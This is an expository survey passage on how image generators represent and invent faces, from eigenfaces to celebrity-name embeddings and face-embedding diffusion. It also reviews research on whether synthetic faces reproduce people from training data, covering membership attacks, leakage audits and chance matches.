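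### Eigenfaces

The simplest version dates from the 1990s, when Turk and Pentland represented faces as sums of a few basic patterns, the eigenfaces. Kim and colleagues count this among the landmarks of face recognition. The patterns come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The program subtracts the average face from every photograph in a collection, then looks for the pattern of lighter and darker pixels that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. This is the first eigenface. The next one accounts for as much as possible of what is left, and so on. A face is then approximately

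face ≈ **a** + w₁**e**₁ + w₂**e**₂ + …

where **a** is the average face, **e**₁ and **e**₂ are eigenfaces, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much of each to add.

Suppose that photographs have only four pixels and that the program keeps two eigenfaces.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average face | 120 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| First eigenface | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Second eigenface | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
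| New person | 134 | 100 | 96 | 110 |
| Reconstruction | 132 | 102 | 98 | 108 |

The new person's four pixels differ from the average by 14, 10, −4 and 0. Multiplying these differences by the first eigenface, pixel by pixel, and adding the results gives a weight of 7 + 5 − 2 + 0 = 10. The second eigenface gives 7 + 5 + 2 + 0 = 14. The reconstructed first pixel is 120 + 10 × ½ + 14 × ½ = 132. Each reconstructed pixel is off by 2, even though the collection never included the new person and the program kept only two numbers about them.

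Each eigenface is itself a weighted sum of the photographs in the collection, so the reconstruction is a mixture of other people. Unlike the shares in a morph, the weights can be negative, so the program can subtract features as well as add them and produce faces that no morph of the same people would.

Four eigenfaces would reconstruct the face exactly, but they would do the same for any other four-pixel picture, even one that isn't a face. Reconstructing an absent person's face is therefore informative only when there are far fewer weights than pixels.

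Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Arc2Face* that PCA on photographs requires exact alignment, cannot describe hair, and handles changes in expression and lighting poorly. Adding two pictures with different hairstyles gives two faint hairstyles, as in a crude morph.

### GAN inversion

A GAN avoids these ghosts because it draws every face anew, but no simple multiplication gives the latent code for a particular photograph. GAN inversion finds the code by searching:

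1. Start from some latent code, such as the average one.
2. Generate the face and measure how far it is from the photograph.
3. Calculate which small change to the code would reduce the difference, and make that change.
4. Repeat until the difference stops shrinking.

The result is the code that produces the face closest to the photograph. If the person was not in the training set, a close match means the generator could already produce that face, or one very like it.

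Some methods give each layer of StyleGAN its own code, although the generator normally sends the same code to all of them. This improves the fit to the target photograph but leads to combinations that random sampling would hardly ever produce. Other methods continue to train the generator on the photograph, so their success doesn't show that the original generator could produce the person.

### Celeb Basis

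A text-to-image model already has a way to call up particular people, which is to use their names. Yuan, Cun and colleagues (2023), in *Inserting Anybody in Diffusion Models via Celeb Basis*, applied the eigenface recipe to names instead of photographs:

1. They collected about 1,500 celebrity names from Wikipedia and kept the 691 that Stable Diffusion could depict consistently, alone and together with other celebrities.
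2. They looked up the text encoder's embeddings for each name, which are lists of 768 numbers, one list per word or part of a word. They kept the first two, roughly the first name and the last name.
3. They averaged the 691 first-name embeddings and calculated 512 principal components, then did the same for the last names.
4. They represented a new person by an invented two-part name. Each part is the corresponding average plus a weighted sum of its 512 components.

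As a formula, each part of the invented name is

**v** = **c̄** + α₁**b**₁ + α₂**b**₂ + … + α₅₁₂**b**₅₁₂

where **c̄** is the average celebrity embedding, the **b**s are the principal components and the αs are the weights. The two parts need 1,024 weights in total, and these are all that the program stores about the person.

ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network, turns one photograph into an embedding, and a small added network translates the embedding into the weights. The program adjusts the small network for about three minutes, until the invented name helps Stable Diffusion remove noise from the photograph. The image generator, the text encoder and the components stay fixed, whereas DreamBooth changes nearly a billion numbers in the model.

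Yuan and colleagues tested Celeb Basis on faces generated by StyleGAN, so that the targets were unlikely to be in Stable Diffusion's training data. They measured the average ArcFace similarity between each target and the pictures generated from its invented name. Celeb Basis scored 0.21, Custom Diffusion 0.14 and DreamBooth 0.05. Textual Inversion, which searches for a new word embedding without any celebrity components, scored 0.30, but it tended to copy the input picture and ignore the rest of the prompt.

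The typical Celeb Basis score of 0.21 indicates a modest likeness. *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models* (Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross, 2023) puts the match threshold of one ArcFace network at 0.2125 for a false match rate of 0.1%. If the network that produced the Celeb Basis score behaves similarly, a typical Celeb Basis picture is on the border between a match and a non-match.

It is also unclear how much the celebrities matter. Fitting a name with 512 of a possible 768 components is a much weaker restriction than describing a photograph with a few dozen eigenfaces. When Yuan and colleagues varied the number of components, the similarity was 0.11 with 64, 0.07 with 256, 0.22 with 512 and 0.08 with 768. These results are too erratic to show how many celebrity directions a new face needs. Cutting the celebrity list to 350 names lowered the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.20.

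### StableIdentity and MagicNaming

*StableIdentity* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses averages and standard deviations instead of principal components. It calculates them at each position across the name embeddings of 326 celebrities whose first and last names each correspond to a single embedding. A face recognition network and a small trainable network produce two embeddings for the new person, which the method rescales to match the celebrity statistics. If a number is 1.5 standard deviations above the average of its own embedding, and the celebrity embeddings average 0.02 at that position with a standard deviation of 0.01, the number becomes 0.02 + 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.035. The new name then statistically resembles a celebrity's but is not an explicit sum of celebrity names.

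Wang and colleagues tested StableIdentity and Celeb Basis on 70 non-celebrity faces from FFHQ, with 40 prompts each. The average ArcFace similarity was 0.37 for StableIdentity and 0.26 for Celeb Basis. Methods that don't rely on celebrity names scored from 0.13 to 0.37.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MagicNaming*, trained a network to predict a name embedding directly from a photograph. Their examples came from 42,000 celebrities with about 810,000 pictures, so a new person requires no further training. They then move the predicted name away from the average name:

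name′ = average + 5 × (name − average)

This applies the identity-strength formula at 500%, then rescales the result to a fixed length. The strong exaggeration suggests that the predicted names are too close to the average to produce a distinct person on their own.

The method was tested on 20 people whom SDXL could not depict consistently by name. In prompts that place the person in a scene, the similarity to the reference photograph was 0.40. The paper's headline score of 0.56 measures how alike the generated pictures are, not how much they resemble the target. The published procedure compares each picture with a random one from the whole test set. Taken literally, this would mostly compare pictures of different people, so the 0.40 is more informative. It apparently comes from a different face network, FaceNet, and is not directly comparable with the ArcFace scores.

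Each study also tested a version with more freedom to depart from the celebrity names or from the original generator.

| Method | Celebrity names | Similarity to the target | Similarity with more freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb Basis | 691 | 0.22 | 0.25 (no celebrity components) |
| StableIdentity | 326 | 0.37 | 0.48 (no rescaling) |
| MagicNaming | 42,000 | 0.40 | up to 0.50 (generator trained further) |

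In all three cases, the freer version produced a better likeness but followed prompts less well. StableIdentity without rescaling, for example, tended to produce the same frontal portrait whatever the prompt. The closest celebrity-like name thus only approximates the person. Some of what distinguishes an individual seems to lie outside the space that celebrity names cover.

### Two people in one prompt

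Putting two names side by side in a prompt normally produces two people. Stable Diffusion can depict Barack Obama and Anne Hathaway shaking hands. Yuan and colleagues show the same for pairs of invented names, and their results were better when they fitted several new people jointly.

Averaging two names is different, because the model then receives one name. Yuan and colleagues picked two celebrities at random and mixed their embeddings as λ**v**₁ + (1 − λ)**v**₂, with λ between 0 and 1. The result was a single human face, and the invented person could appear in scenes with other celebrities. Zhao and colleagues blended points in their own name space and reported that the proportions controlled the fictional character's appearance, and that the character stayed recognisable from one picture to the next.

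Both studies show these blends only as example pictures. Neither measured how similar the invented person was to the two celebrities, so it is unclear whether a 50/50 name produces an equal mix of both, mostly one, or neither. The text encoder and the image generator both process the name further, and either could turn an even mixture into a face that resembles one celebrity more than the other.

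The Arc2Morph tests provide better evidence. Arc2Face generated each face from the average of two people's embeddings, and commercial face matchers usually accepted it as a match for both people.

### People as sets of model weights

DreamBooth stores a person as changes to the model's weights, so it may be possible to do arithmetic on whole models. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid and colleagues (2024) made about 65,000 customised versions of one Stable Diffusion model. For each one, they took a CelebA photograph, generated several pictures of the same person, and trained the model on them with a method that changes only 100,000 numbers. They treated each list of changes as a data point and used PCA to describe it with a much shorter list of numbers.

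To invent a person, Dravid and colleagues drew each of these weights at random from a bell curve with the average and spread found among the 65,000 models. Each new set of weights gave a model that consistently depicted one realistic person. When they compared these people with those in the closest original models, they found different faces with some shared features, such as the jawline and eye shape in one case and the nose and eye shape in another.

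This addresses the question of random resemblance more directly than the name-based methods do, because nobody supplied a target, but it is still a comparison by eye on a few examples. CelebA has only 10,177 people, so the 65,000 models must include at least six per celebrity on average. A sampled model that lies between several models of the same celebrity would be a mixture of that person's photographs, and comparing it only with its closest neighbour might not reveal this.

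The same space allows edits by addition. Dravid and colleagues found directions that separate, for example, models of men from models of women, and moved a person's weights along them. The effect on the person's identity depended on the attribute, with an identity score of 0.72 after making the eyes smaller and 0.45 after changing the gender. They could also fit a new person from a single picture, even a painting, by adjusting only the principal component coefficients.

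### Generating from a face embedding

Arc2Face generates a person's face from only the 512 numbers of an ArcFace embedding, without a name or weights customised for that person. It puts this embedding in place of one word in a fixed prompt, "photo of a … person". Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion's text encoder and image generator to turn the modified prompt into a face.

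They also tested how many people a model must be trained on before it can depict people outside its training data. They trained a smaller model three times, on FFHQ (70,000 images), on a tenth of the WebFace42M collection (about 4 million images of 200,000 people) and on all of WebFace42M. They then generated pictures of 400 real and 500 synthetic faces and measured each picture's ArcFace similarity to its target. The model trained on FFHQ preserved identity poorly. Training on WebFace42M preserved it much better, even with only a tenth of the collection, although the images were only 112 pixels wide.

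This is the most direct support for the idea that a rich enough space of faces includes people absent from the training data. It does not show whether the number of people or the number of photographs matters more, because FFHQ has fewer of both. FFHQ also generally has only one photograph per person, so a model has little chance to learn what stays the same when someone turns their head.

For the final version, Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues upscaled 21 million WebFace42M images of about one million people and added FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, a sharper subset of CelebA.

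### Reaching a person and landing on one

Except for the random sampling by Dravid and colleagues, all of these methods take the target's photograph or embedding as input. Someone who types a prompt without such information supplies none of the 1,024 weights or 512 numbers. Inversion can show that a face lies within a generator's range, but not how often random sampling would produce it.

That depends partly on how many distinguishable people the generator can produce. Boddeti and colleagues estimated this number, called the generator's identity capacity. Embeddings rescaled to length one lie on the surface of a sphere, where the generated faces together cover a large cap and the pictures of one person cover a smaller one. The capacity is the area of the large cap divided by the area of the small one, after widening both according to the match threshold. On a circle, the caps would be arcs.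 If all the faces spanned 100° and each person spanned 4°, at most 25 people would fit, ignoring the widening.

They measured the large cap from 50,000 faces generated by StyleGAN3. Because StyleGAN3 cannot produce several pictures of one person on request, they took the small cap from the match threshold for real photographs. The upper bound was 1.43 million people at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, 17,960 at 1% and 562 at 10%. A more lenient matcher lumps more faces together and so finds fewer people. (Kim and colleagues' summary has this the wrong way round.)

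These numbers are best read as orders of magnitude. In 512 dimensions, the area of a cap grows roughly with the 511th power of the sine of its angle, so two caps whose sines differ by less than 3% can differ in area by a factor of 1.43 million. A small error in either angle therefore changes the estimated capacity enormously. Boddeti and colleagues' estimate varied with the collection of real photographs they used to set the small cap.

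If StyleGAN3's faces fell evenly into 1.43 million regions, one of which contained a particular real person, a batch of 50,000 random faces would have about a 3.4% chance of including a face from that region. In practice, the chance would be higher for people with typical faces, because faces crowd together near the average, and lower for people with distinctive ones. It would also depend on the training data. Boddeti and colleagues found a lower capacity for people under 20 in two generators trained on CelebA-HQ, which contains few of them, but no clear difference between men and women.

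Under the same assumption, about 870 pairs among the 50,000 faces would share a region. Boddeti and colleagues looked at high-scoring pairs from an earlier version of StyleGAN, which had a similar capacity, and even the most similar faces did not appear to be the same person. A region of the matcher's space can evidently contain faces that viewers would tell apart. If a generated face falls in a real person's region, software using this threshold might therefore match the two even though nobody would notice a likeness.

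### Counting people who stay distinct

Capacity is lower if a generator's pictures of the same person vary too much. For this reason, the diffusion model DCFace had a capacity of at most 11,900 people at an FMR of 0.1%. Kim and colleagues report that DCFace has produced 20,000 invented identities, but this exceeds the upper bound, so some of them would probably count as the same person at that threshold. They also report that a newer generator, Vec2Face, has produced up to 200,000 well-separated identities after training on about seven times as many images. They conclude that capacity grows with the diversity of the training data, but the evidence is thin because it comes from two generators with different designs.

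In *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification*, Razeghi (2026) replaced the cap areas with a direct count. The capacity of a sample is the size of the largest set of invented people in which at least 95% of the image pairs showing any one person match, and at least 95% of the image pairs showing any two different people do not. Razeghi applied this measure to 200 people from DigiFace-1M, a collection of computer-rendered faces built from 511 three-dimensional scans, according to Kim and colleagues. Razeghi used 50 other DigiFace people to set each matcher's threshold at an FMR of 0.1%.

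The largest set contained 58 of the 200 people with the best of three matchers, 9 with another and 2 with the third. With the best matcher, 130 people were excluded because their own pictures did not match each other often enough, and 12 more because they were too similar to someone else. Razeghi cautions that a count from 200 people does not estimate how many the generator could produce in total.

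A separate test gives clearer evidence of crowding. Razeghi set each matcher's threshold on real photographs at a false match rate of 0.1% and applied it to the rendered faces. Between 2.55% and 9.06% of the pairs of different people matched, which is 25 to 90 times the intended rate. The rendered people occupy a much smaller part of the matcher's space than real people do. DigiFace doesn't learn to draw faces from photographs, so the size of this effect may be different for GANs or diffusion models.

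Designers can also choose where to place invented people in the matcher's space instead of sampling them at random. Razeghi describes work by Ji and colleagues that places them at a distance from one another and from a list of enrolled real people. The method does not keep them away from real people who are not on the list.

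## Whether invented faces match people in the training data

A generator can produce a real person's face even when nobody has asked for that person. Researchers measure how often this happens by comparing generated faces with the generator's training photographs. The best-known early tests, from 2021 to 2024, examined StyleGAN and other GANs, an older kind of generator that diffusion models have largely displaced. Newer tests cover diffusion models and the synthetic face datasets made with them. Researchers find resemblances in nearly all the tests, but can rarely show that training caused them.

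### Comparing averages across five matchers

In *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!* (2021), Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn asked whether identity information from FFHQ, StyleGAN2's training set, reaches the faces the model generates. They generated 70,000 faces and discarded every image, real or generated, that any of five face matchers failed to process, leaving 69,372 generated faces and 57,094 real ones. They paired the real photographs with one another to make 28,547 pairs of strangers, and also paired each real photograph with one generated face. If generated faces contain traces of the training identities, the mixed pairs should score as more alike than the pairs of strangers.

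| Matcher | Gap between the two averages, in standard deviations | More alike |
|---|---|---|
| face_recognition | 0.09 | strangers |
| FaceNet | 0.11 | strangers |
| ArcFace | 0.38 | mixed pairs |
| SphereFace | 0.44 | mixed pairs |
| MegaMatcher | 0.01 | no significant difference |

Only ArcFace and SphereFace gave the expected result, and the effect was small. On a separate set of photographs, ArcFace's average scores for same-person and different-person pairs were 9.6 standard deviations apart. With a gap of 0.38, a typical generated face is far from matching its partner.

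MegaMatcher, the most accurate of the five matchers, detected no leakage, although the researchers had guessed that more accurate matchers would detect more. For two example photographs, the closest generated faces scored 9 on MegaMatcher, which requires a score of 72 for a false match rate of 0.0001%. The results from ArcFace and SphereFace may have agreed because the two matchers learn by similar methods.

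A small average gap can still matter near the match threshold. At the ArcFace threshold where one in 1,000 pairs of strangers matched, the mixed pairs matched 6.6 times as often. Tinsley and colleagues conclude that a matcher is that much more likely to confuse a generated face with someone in the training data than with someone outside it.

Their test cannot show this, because every real photograph in it came from the training data. They had photographs of 333 other people but used them only to rank the matchers. A simpler explanation for the gap is that they generated the faces at ψ = 0.5, which moves each one halfway towards the average, and a face near the average is somewhat similar to everybody. People outside FFHQ might have matched the generated faces just as often.

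### Identity membership attacks

A membership attack tries to find out whether a particular picture was in a model's training set. An identity membership attack asks the same about a person, and the attacker doesn't need any of the photographs that the model trained on. In 2021, Webster and colleagues carried out such an attack in four steps:

1. The attacker collects other photographs of many people, some of whom may be in the training set, and trains a network to name the person in a picture. In the main experiments there were 8,631 people, all from VGGFace2.
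2. The attacker generates two faces for every person on the list, or 17,262 in total.
3. The network assigns each generated face to the person on the list whom it most resembles.
4. The attacker counts the faces assigned to each person. An even spread would give everybody two, so anyone with 20 or more is a suspect.

Webster and his colleagues trained StyleGAN on different numbers of people, with about 360 photographs of each, then checked the people they suspected were in the training data against the list of those who actually were. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

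| People in the training set | Suspects | Correct suspects | Share correct | Share correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 69 | 17 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 58 | 74 | 30 | 41% | 0.7% |
| 111 | 59 | 41 | 69% | 1.3% |
| 220 | 49 | 37 | 76% | 2.5% |
| 440 | 28 | 12 | 43% | 5.1% |
| 880 | 21 | 3 | 14% | 10.2% |

With 220 people in the training set, three in four of the attack's suspected matches were correct, but it missed 183 people. With 880 people, it did little better than guessing. The decline was steeper for an older, smaller GAN, from 49 of 58 people found to 3 of 111. The researchers suspect that a small network cannot overfit to so many people.

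These results are better evidence of leakage than the comparison of averages, because most of the 8,631 people were not in the training set. If the resemblances were coincidental, the attack would pick out these people too, and the share of suspects who were in the training set would stay close to the guessing rate. However, the network must assign every generated face to somebody, even when the likeness is weak. A high count shows that the generator tends to produce faces like that person's, but an acquaintance might not recognise any of them.

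The attack also found people more easily when the training data held more photographs of them. In a second experiment, Webster and colleagues trained StyleGAN on 2,000 people with 20 photographs each and another 80 people with 300 each. The attack produced 32 suspects, including 18 of the 80. Guessing would have found fewer than one. A large and varied collection therefore did not protect the people who appeared in it unusually often. Longer training also made the attack more precise, even after the images had stopped improving. Similarly, later work found that diffusion models reach good quality before they begin to copy.

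In MIT Technology Review's *AI fake-face generators can be rewound to reveal the real faces*, Webster suggests that people could use the method to check whether somebody trained an AI on their data without consent. The results suggest this would work mainly for people with many photographs in a fairly small training set. A negative result would be weak evidence that someone's photographs weren't used, since the attack missed most of the people in the training data.

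*Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) extends the question to diffusion models. Its attack uses photographs of one person and assumes that a model reconstructs images similar to its training data more consistently than other images. The attack works better with several photographs of the person.

Much of the work on diffusion models still concerns individual images. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) tests whether a model trained on a given image by estimating how accurately the model reconstructs it and how densely training images cluster around it, using as few as two queries to the model. On datasets including CelebA, it detected up to three times as many training images as earlier attacks when each wrongly flagged 1% of images not used in training. Such a test could show that a model trained on someone's portrait even if none of its generated faces looks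 like that person.

### SynthProv and the "leaking reals"

Singh and colleagues tried to trace a generated face to particular training photographs. Their method, SynthProv, measures the distance between a generated face and a photograph in two ways and multiplies the results.

One distance comes from a face matcher. The other comes from the latent space of StyleGAN2, where the researchers looked for a direction along which the picture changes but the matcher still sees the same person. Movement in that direction shouldn't count as a change of identity, so they measure only the part of the difference at right angles to it:

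latent identity distance = |**v**| sin θ

Here **v** is the difference between two latent codes and θ is the angle between **v** and the identity-preserving direction. If two codes are 5 units apart and **v** extends 4 units along that direction, their identity distance is 3. For real photographs, a separate network estimates the codes, which is another form of GAN inversion.

The search then works as follows:

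1. Average the latent codes of two to six generated faces and generate a composite face from the result.
2. Find up to ten other generated faces that the matcher places at least as close to the composite as its nearest ingredient.
3. For each training photograph, multiply the two distances to each of these faces and to each ingredient, and average the products.
4. Rank the photographs. The five with the lowest averages are the "leaking reals" for that composite.

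Suppose photograph A has a matcher distance of 0.6 and a latent distance of 3, while photograph B has a matcher distance of 0.5 and a latent distance of 4. Multiplying the two distances gives 1.8 for A and 2.0 for B, so A ranks first, although B would rank first by matcher distance alone.

Singh and colleagues made 10,000 composites for each number of ingredients, using generators trained on FFHQ and on CelebA-HQ. For comparison, they also made composites from the estimated codes of real photographs. Face matchers scored the real faces that appeared to leak as closer to the generated composites than real people were to composites made from their own photographs. The researchers take this as evidence that identities leak from the training data.

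The comparison is biased towards that conclusion. The leaking real photographs are the five closest matches out of 70,000 or 30,000, and the ranking itself uses a matcher distance. The real people in the comparison were chosen at random, and averaging had diluted their features. Estimating their codes may also have lost some of their identity. A search through 70,000 photographs that StyleGAN2 had never seen might also find five very close matches.

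The researchers also report that composites have more real faces nearby than single generated faces do. With ArcFace on FFHQ, the density score was 5.20 for composites and 3.13 for single faces. They attribute this to identity information that accumulates when faces are combined. But averaging moves a face towards the centre of face space, where real faces are densest, so the score would probably rise even without leakage. SynthProv is more useful for producing a list of candidates than for showing that any of them contributed to the face.

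### Searching every pair

In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Shahreza and Marcel examined six synthetic face datasets. Three came from diffusion models (DCFace and two versions of IDiff-Face), two from GANs (SFace and IDNet), and one from a combination of both (GANDiffFace). They used a matcher to compare every generated image with every photograph that had trained the generator. For DCFace, they compared half a million generated images with 494,414 photographs from CASIA-WebFace, or about 250 billion pairs. They then inspected the 1,500 highest-scoring pairs for each dataset.

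Nearly every generated image scored above the match threshold with at least one training photograph. The threshold was set on a separate benchmark at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, reported in the paper as the false accept rate.

Several DCFace images differed only slightly from a training photograph, which suggests memorisation, and the researchers easily found leaked matches among the top 100 pairs. In other datasets, the generated face had a different pose or lighting but seemed to show the same person as a training photograph, which would be identity leakage without copying the photograph.

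Observers rejected many of the other high-scoring pairs. Some showed young children, whom matchers often confuse and people also find hard to tell apart. Most of these came from generators trained on FFHQ, which contains many young children. Some generated images in DCFace, IDNet and SFace did not contain a face. In the remaining rejected pairs, the observers saw two different people or could not be sure.

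Shahreza and Marcel counted a pair as a leak only if several observers agreed unanimously. They do not say how many of the 1,500 pairs met this standard, so the study provides examples from all six datasets but no leakage rate. They also conclude that similarity scores alone are not yet enough to calculate one.

A matcher produces an embedding for any image, even one without a face, and unusual images can end up close together. In *Beyond Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) found that one CASIA-WebFace photograph of a person in a face mask was among the closest matches for seven synthetic datasets. One of the seven, DigiFace-1M, is computer-rendered and its faces were not learned from CASIA-WebFace, so the match must come from how the matcher treats masks or malformed images.

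### Filtering out faces that look too much like real people

Before releasing a dataset, many developers compare the generated faces with the training photographs and delete those that score as too similar. DCFace's developers did this, but Shahreza and Marcel still found obvious leaks in the dataset. The developers of Vec2Face, a GAN-based dataset, reported that 0.4% of their generated samples overlapped with real identities and discarded them, but Borsukiewicz and his co-authors suspected leakage in the rest.

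A filter can catch only the likenesses its matcher detects, and another matcher may detect others. DCFace also combines an invented face with the style of a real photograph, so a real person's features could enter through that photograph too.

Choosing the threshold is harder. Using one matcher throughout, Borsukiewicz and his co-authors found that a generated face's closest CASIA-WebFace photograph most often scored below 0.4. In Vec2Face, pairs of pictures of the same invented person averaged 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.13. If reproduced training identities score about that high, and the scores follow a bell curve, a filter at 0.4 would miss roughly a third of them in a single comparison. A lower threshold would catch more but also delete many faces whose closest match is a coincidence. At the FMR of 0.01% that Shahreza and Marcel used, a filter would have deleted almost every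 generated face.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Real Faces* also surveys current synthetic datasets by finding the CASIA-WebFace photograph closest to each generated image. These closest matches typically had similar scores across all the datasets, but GANDiffFace, Vec2Face and SFace2 had long tails of unusually high scores. When the researchers inspected the top pairs by eye, leakage seemed clearest in IDNet and IDiff-Face.

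The results for GANDiffFace and IDiff-Face are puzzling because neither dataset's face generator trained on CASIA-WebFace. Borsukiewicz and his co-authors suggest that the real collections overlap, so a celebrity in CASIA-WebFace might also appear in FFHQ. This is hard to check because FFHQ has no identity labels. The high scores could also be chance matches.

*Data Synthesis with Diverse Styles for Face Recognition via 3DMM-Guided Diffusion* (2025) reports a more reassuring result for its own dataset, MorphFace, which was generated by a diffusion model trained on CASIA-WebFace. Using one image per person, the researchers scored the similarity of about 10,000 invented people to each of 10,500 real ones. These scores were far lower than those between pictures of the same person, which averaged 0.52 for the real people and 0.45 for the invented ones. The researchers conclude that their invented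 people do not come directly from the training data.

That comparison would miss even severe leakage. Ten thousand invented people and 10,500 real ones make 105 million pairs. If every invented person were an exact double of one real person, only 10,000 of those pairs would match, or about one in 10,500, and the overall distribution would look almost the same. The researchers also did a more informative check, in which they looked at the closest real matches to some of the invented faces and found them visually dissimilar.

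*FaceKit* also includes a privacy audit. Its developers trained a StyleGAN3 generator on 3,602 photographs of 2,547 patients with rare diseases and held back 957 photographs of 661 other patients as a control group. The audit measures how far each generated face and each held-back photograph is from the nearest training photograph. If 5% of the held-back photographs lie within a certain distance of a training photograph, about 5% of the generated faces should too. A much higher share of generated faces would indicate leakage.

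The audit uses three matchers and compares faces only within the same disease, because a genetic syndrome can make unrelated patients look alike. It checks the matchers on pairs of photographs of the same patient taken no more than six months apart, since a child's face changes as it grows.

The most recent large test of text-to-image models, by Alper and colleagues, used prompts that name people. The name determines which photograph to compare with the generated picture, so a high score is much less likely to be a coincidence than in a search through thousands of candidates. Alper and colleagues also used two measures that need no photograph: how much the pictures generated for a name differ from one another, and how close they are to the pictures for other names. Together, these accounted for 58% of the variation in likeness for the base version of SDXL and 33% to 44% for the other three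 models.

It is unclear whether current text-to-image models reproduce people from their training data when the prompt names nobody. No one seems to have searched for such cases. Developers rarely release their full training data, and comparing every generated face with billions of training images would take an enormous amount of computation.

### The closest of many thousands

At an FMR of 0.01%, a matcher that compares one generated face with the 70,000 photographs in FFHQ should find about seven matches by chance. If the comparisons were independent, fewer than one generated face in 1,000 would have no match. Shahreza and Marcel found a match for nearly every generated image, which is close to what chance alone would produce for the datasets based on FFHQ.

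For CASIA-WebFace, the same calculation predicts 49 chance matches per face, but it counts every photograph as an independent comparison, and the collection has many photographs of each person. Counting each of its 10,575 people as one comparison gives about one chance match per face, and about 65% of generated faces would have at least one. The true share probably lies between 65% and 100%. Larger collections produce more chance matches. If only one in 100 of the five billion images behind some text-to-image models showed a face, a generated face would have about 5,000.

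Even among the 1,500 highest-scoring pairs in the DCFace search, some could show different people who merely look alike, and careful observers might accept them as the same person. The search covered 250 billion pairs, so a threshold that accepted only one in a billion pairs of strangers would still let through about 250.

Chance is unlikely to explain the DCFace images that reproduce almost an entire photograph. It is also unlikely to explain the StyleGAN results with small training sets, because people outside those sets rarely became suspects. But it may well explain generated faces that resemble a person in the training data without resembling any one photograph. In 2026, Borsukiewicz and colleagues found widespread matches between generated faces and real collections that a generator had never used, which they call phantom leakage.

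## Telling a reproduced identity from a chance resemblance

When a face matcher matches a generated face to a real photograph, the likeness may come from the training data, from a name or picture that a user supplied, or from chance. If the match came from searching a large collection, chance is usually enough to explain it.

### How many strangers match by accident

Suppose someone compares one generated face with all 494,414 photographs in CASIA-WebFace, at the false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% that Frontex recommends for border gates. If the generator had nothing to do with any of the people in the collection, the expected number of matches would be

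494,414 × 0.001 ≈ 494

At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, the probability of at least one chance match among N photographs would be 1 − 0.999ᴺ if the comparisons were independent. That probability passes 50% at 693 photographs and 99% at about 4,600. Keeping the risk of any false match across CASIA-WebFace to 1% would require an FMR of about one in 49 million.

The collection has many photographs of each person, so the comparisons are not independent and chance matches come in clumps. The average is still 494, but the matches are spread unevenly across faces. A face near the centre of face space may have thousands and a distinctive one very few. Counting each person as one comparison still gives about 11 chance matches on average, and only one face in 39,000 would have none.

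The arithmetic also makes a much shakier assumption, that a threshold set on one collection gives the same error rate on another. Borsukiewicz and colleagues set their thresholds on pairs of strangers from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of news photographs whose test protocol has 3,000 such pairs. An error rate of one in a thousand is only three of those pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.3%. That would mean 100 to 1,400 chance matches in CASIA-WebFace.

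A further difficulty is that generated faces may not resemble one another, or real people, the way real strangers do. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran 24 face recognition models on 12 synthetic datasets and 7 real ones and checked whether the models' error rates rose and fell together. At the equal error rate, an undemanding setting, the correlation with real data was 0.96 or more for seven of the synthetic datasets. At the strictest setting, which allows no false matches, the correlations for those seven fell to between 0.62 and 0.81. The researchers attribute the drop to an unnatural number of very similar pairs of different invented people. The strictest setting depends on the single most similar pair among 3,000, so some of the drop is probably noise. Still, the synthetic datasets differed most from real ones at the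 extreme scores, which are the only scores a search for the closest match uses.

### Phantom leakage

Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested how much this matters by looking for leakage from real collections the generator had never used. They compared nine synthetic face datasets with four real collections (CASIA-WebFace, CelebA, FFHQ and WebFace4M) and found the closest real photograph to every generated image. They then applied the usual leakage test, counting the share of generated images whose closest photograph scored above the threshold, using five matchers separately and also the average of their scores. For each pairing of a synthetic dataset and a real collection, they noted whether the generator had used the collection, either as training photographs or as the source of the identities that steered it.

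For CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M, the share was 100% or just below it for all nine datasets. For example, SynFace's generator was trained only on FFHQ, yet every SynFace image matched someone in CASIA-WebFace. The researchers count such matches as phantom leakage. Chance can account for all the SynFace matches, because at this FMR practically every face should match someone in a collection of that size. Overlap between FFHQ and CASIA-WebFace may explain some of them, but not all.

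On the two smaller collections the result depended mainly on the matcher.

| Generated images that match someone | Did the generator use the collection? | IResNet18 | TransFace | EdgeFace | Five matchers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperFace against CelebA | yes | 0.3% | 57.4% | 97.4% | 8.8% |
| CemiFace against CelebA | no | 0.4% | 88.5% | 99.1% | 19.7% |
| SFace2 against CelebA | no | 0.7% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 37.7% |
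| IDiff-Face against FFHQ | yes | 19.6% | 89.3% | 99.7% | 68.4% |
| SFace2 against FFHQ | no | 1.1% | 85.2% | 97.4% | 23.2% |

With thresholds set at the same nominal error rate, a test of HyperFace using IResNet18 would suggest that almost nothing had leaked from CelebA, while a test using EdgeFace would suggest that almost everything had. CelebA has 202,599 photographs, so a false match rate of 0.1% predicts about 200 chance matches per face, but IResNet18 found no match for 99.7% of the HyperFace images. For this matcher, the threshold that let through one LFW pair in a thousand was much stricter between HyperFace and CelebA.

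Averaging the matchers' results reduces their disagreement but does not make the test reliable. Two of the nine datasets, HyperFace and Digi2Real, come from generators trained on CelebA, yet they had the lowest averaged match rates against it. The test did better on FFHQ. The six datasets whose generators had used FFHQ all scored higher than the three whose generators had not, but the lowest score among the six was 26.2%, and the highest among the three was 25.1%.

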